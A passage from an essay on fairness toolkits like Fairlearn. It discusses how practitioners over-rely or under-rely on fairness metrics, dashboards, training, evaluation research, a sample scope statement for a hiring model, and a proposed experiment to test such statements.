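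Liu and colleagues themselves warn against relying too heavily on the tree or believing that its conclusions are always correct. They found that someone who applied it to data on reoffending could reasonably end up choosing demographic parity. They consider that choice questionable, partly because the police watch minority communities more closely, which distorts the records.

Unlike an unexplained choice, a tree lets two colleagues who disagree about a metric go back through the questions and find where their answers differ. This only works if the team keeps the answers as well as the recommended metric. No practitioners took part in the evaluation, so it's unknown whether users would go back through the questions or simply accept the result.

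### Dashboards and reports for non-engineers

Toolkit users often have to persuade other people with the numbers it produces. Six of Deng and colleagues' participants found the Fairlearn dashboard useful, and one said that company leaders would need "compelling visualizations" before they adopted a toolkit. A survey respondent wanted reports for internal use and scorecards for customers and investors. Better reports could reduce under-reliance by making it harder for managers to ignore a real gap.

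Scorecards could also spread over-reliance. The dashboard reassured one participant even though it didn't explain the mitigation methods that had worried them. In the experiments with investment models, a false warning changed people's choices even though the bars contradicted it. A manager who sees only a green scorecard has even less information. A company also has an incentive to leave the caveats out of a scorecard for investors.

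A more elaborate display may not help, since interactive interpretability tools did not improve people's answers. *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces* points out that visual fairness tools are designed for users who can interpret sophisticated charts and have time to explore them.

Fairlearn's maintainers removed the dashboard in version 0.7.0, released in July 2021, and directed users to ordinary charts. They give no reason in the release notes or the FAQ, and their meeting notes for the following year do not discuss it, so the removal is not evidence that the dashboard misled people. One guess is that the project was short of staff. In September 2021, it was looking for someone with the web-development skills to redesign its site, and an interactive dashboard needs similar skills.

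### Training before use

Some mistakes come from beliefs people held before they opened the software, and a short warning may not change those beliefs. Many practitioners also seem to want to be taught. In Deng and colleagues' survey, 32 of 39 respondents (82%) said they would explore a fairness toolkit to learn about concepts and terms, and 27 (69%) to learn how people usually deal with fairness problems.

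Fairlearn's maintainers listed what practitioners should know and added teaching material to the user guide and the code's reference pages. In May 2022, they noted that their explanation of construct validity suited social scientists better than computer scientists, while their pages on metrics suited computer scientists better. An engineer would therefore follow the calculations easily but have much more trouble understanding the reasons to doubt them.

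Balayn and colleagues recommend training with realistic cases that run from choosing the problem to monitoring the finished system, and that include conversations with the people involved. Their evidence is a small group of participants who had learned from such conversations and were more critical, though people who are already critical may be more likely to seek out these conversations.

Teaching does not always change what people do. Most of the engineers who received written advice from Cowgill and colleagues did not follow it. Compulsory training could also put people off using a toolkit. Deng and colleagues prefer short explanations that appear when the user needs them. These would take less time but could not teach as much.

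### Quick to adopt, easy to misuse

Ten of Deng and colleagues' 11 participants said their employers would only adopt a toolkit that fitted easily into their existing work. Eight mentioned Fairlearn's resemblance to scikit-learn, the library they already used to build models. One said more people would be interested in Fairlearn because it was familiar.

The same familiarity makes it easy to treat a fairness metric like accuracy, as one more line of code. Deng and colleagues describe this as a difficult design problem, because busy practitioners won't use a toolkit that takes too long to learn but may use one irresponsibly if it is too easy.

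However, a toolkit can print group sizes and a confidence interval without slowing users down, whereas a compulsory question takes everyone some time, including people who already know the answer. A toolkit could also save its questions for important moments. For example, it could show metrics immediately to someone exploring data on a laptop, but require them to describe the labels before exporting a report that others will use to approve the model. This might mean less caution early on but more people running the check, though nobody seems to have measured that trade-off.

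Better design helps less when the obstacle is the employer. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2023), Wong, Madaio and Merrill examined how 27 AI ethics toolkits portray the work of ethics. They found a mismatch between the work the toolkits called for and the support they gave. In particular, the toolkits offered little guidance on dealing with power inside organisations. Another pop-up won't help an engineer who fully understands a gap but whose manager wants to release the model anyway.

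### Usability is not effectiveness

Researchers have tested some of these ideas. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024), Berman, Goyal and Madaio analysed 37 publications on evaluating such tools. They found that most evaluations focused on whether people could use the tools and liked them, and paid little attention to whether the tools changed how people developed AI.

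Usability matters because people abandon tools they can't operate. But users could give a dashboard excellent usability ratings even if it makes them overconfident. To test whether a dashboard works, researchers would need to check whether its users reject bad models more often or draw fewer wrong conclusions.

The situation does not seem to have improved much since then, as the 2026 review found hardly any controlled experiments. The evaluation of Retrograde is an exception because it compared people with and without the notifications and looked at the models they built. It did not test whether people understood what they could conclude from a fairness score.

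The critical literature is also less independent than it looks. Michael Madaio worked on the checklist study, the study of 27 toolkits and the review of evaluations, and he was one of Fairlearn's maintainers in 2023. The findings are partly the views of one group of researchers, though this doesn't make them wrong.

### A scope statement for the 200 applicants

A cheap safeguard would be to attach a few sentences to the score itself. In the earlier hiring example, the equal opportunity difference was 0.1. A toolkit could print this underneath:

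> We tested the model on 200 applicants, 100 from each group. It selected 40 of the 50 qualified applicants in group A (80%) and 28 of the 40 in group B (70%), a gap of 10 percentage points. Because the sample is small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 28 points in group A's favour to 8 points in group B's. "Qualified" means that the hiring team marked the applicant as qualified, and there is no record of anyone checking whether the team judged both groups by the same standard. This result is a good reason to test the model on more applicants before using it. It does not show whether the model is fair overall, how it treats other groups, or whether using it is legal.

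The software could write the first two paragraphs from the data. The range is an approximate 95% confidence interval. Someone on the team would have to supply the information about the labels, and the software could print "not stated" if they didn't.

The statement uses counts of people because "40 of 50" is harder to misread than "equal opportunity difference". It also recommends a next step so that readers don't take the limitations as a reason to ignore the score. Narrowing the range to about 5 points on either side would require roughly 570 qualified applicants from each group, which a large employer could probably find in its records.

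The last sentence covers only three wrong conclusions because a complete list would be so long that people would stop reading it. Which ones to include depends on the case, so a tool for hiring should mention the law, while one for skin-cancer images might instead mention patients whose skin tones are missing from the test data.

A scope statement would not solve everything. People can crop it out of a screenshot, and regular users will eventually skip it.

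### How to test it

A randomised experiment could show whether scope statements make people more accurate or only more doubtful. Practitioners would judge 12 toolkit results, all calculated correctly. One group would see only the scores, another the scores with scope statements, and a third the scores with a general warning of the same length, such as a paragraph explaining that fairness is more than a number.

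Each result would come with a proposed conclusion for the participant to accept or reject. Six conclusions would follow from the results, such as "in this test, the model missed a larger share of qualified people in group B". The other six would not, such as "collecting more data will close the gap". Most of the unsupported conclusions should be ones the statement doesn't mention. Otherwise, the experiment would only test whether participants had read the statement.

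Researchers should then count both kinds of mistake separately, for the same reason that studies of AI advice need two reliance ratios. These invented results show why:

| | Accept unsupported conclusions | Reject supported conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 60% | 20% |
| With a statement that helps | 40% | 20% |
| With a statement that only adds doubt | 40% | 40% |

An experiment that reported only the first column would rate both statements as equally successful.

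Showing that the statement does no harm would take more people than showing that it helps. Suppose participants' scores on each measure have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With about 100 people per group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point fall in unsupported conclusions. It would need about 390 per group to have the same chance of ruling out a 5-point rise in rejections of supported conclusions. A more practical version might have 100 people in each of the three groups and aim to rule out only a 10-point rise. The researchers should register these limits in advance.

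Participants should be able to look up where the labels came from, but this should take some time, and they should earn more for accurate answers. This would show whether the statement leads people to investigate, which matters more than whether they can recite it. Comparing the first few results with the last few would show whether people had begun to ignore the statement. Recruiting through employers would help avoid the unqualified applicants who spoiled one round of the *Titanic* study.

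The 12 results can't show whether the scope statement discourages people from using a toolkit at all, because everyone in the experiment has to look at the scores. To test this, the researchers could give the same people a new modelling task two weeks later that includes data on sex and age but does not mention fairness, and count how many compare the groups. If fewer people did so after seeing scope statements than after seeing scores alone, the statements would be causing under-reliance, even if they had improved people's answers in the first session. If the general warning worked as well as the specific statement on every measure, toolkit makers would not need to write a separate statement for each score.
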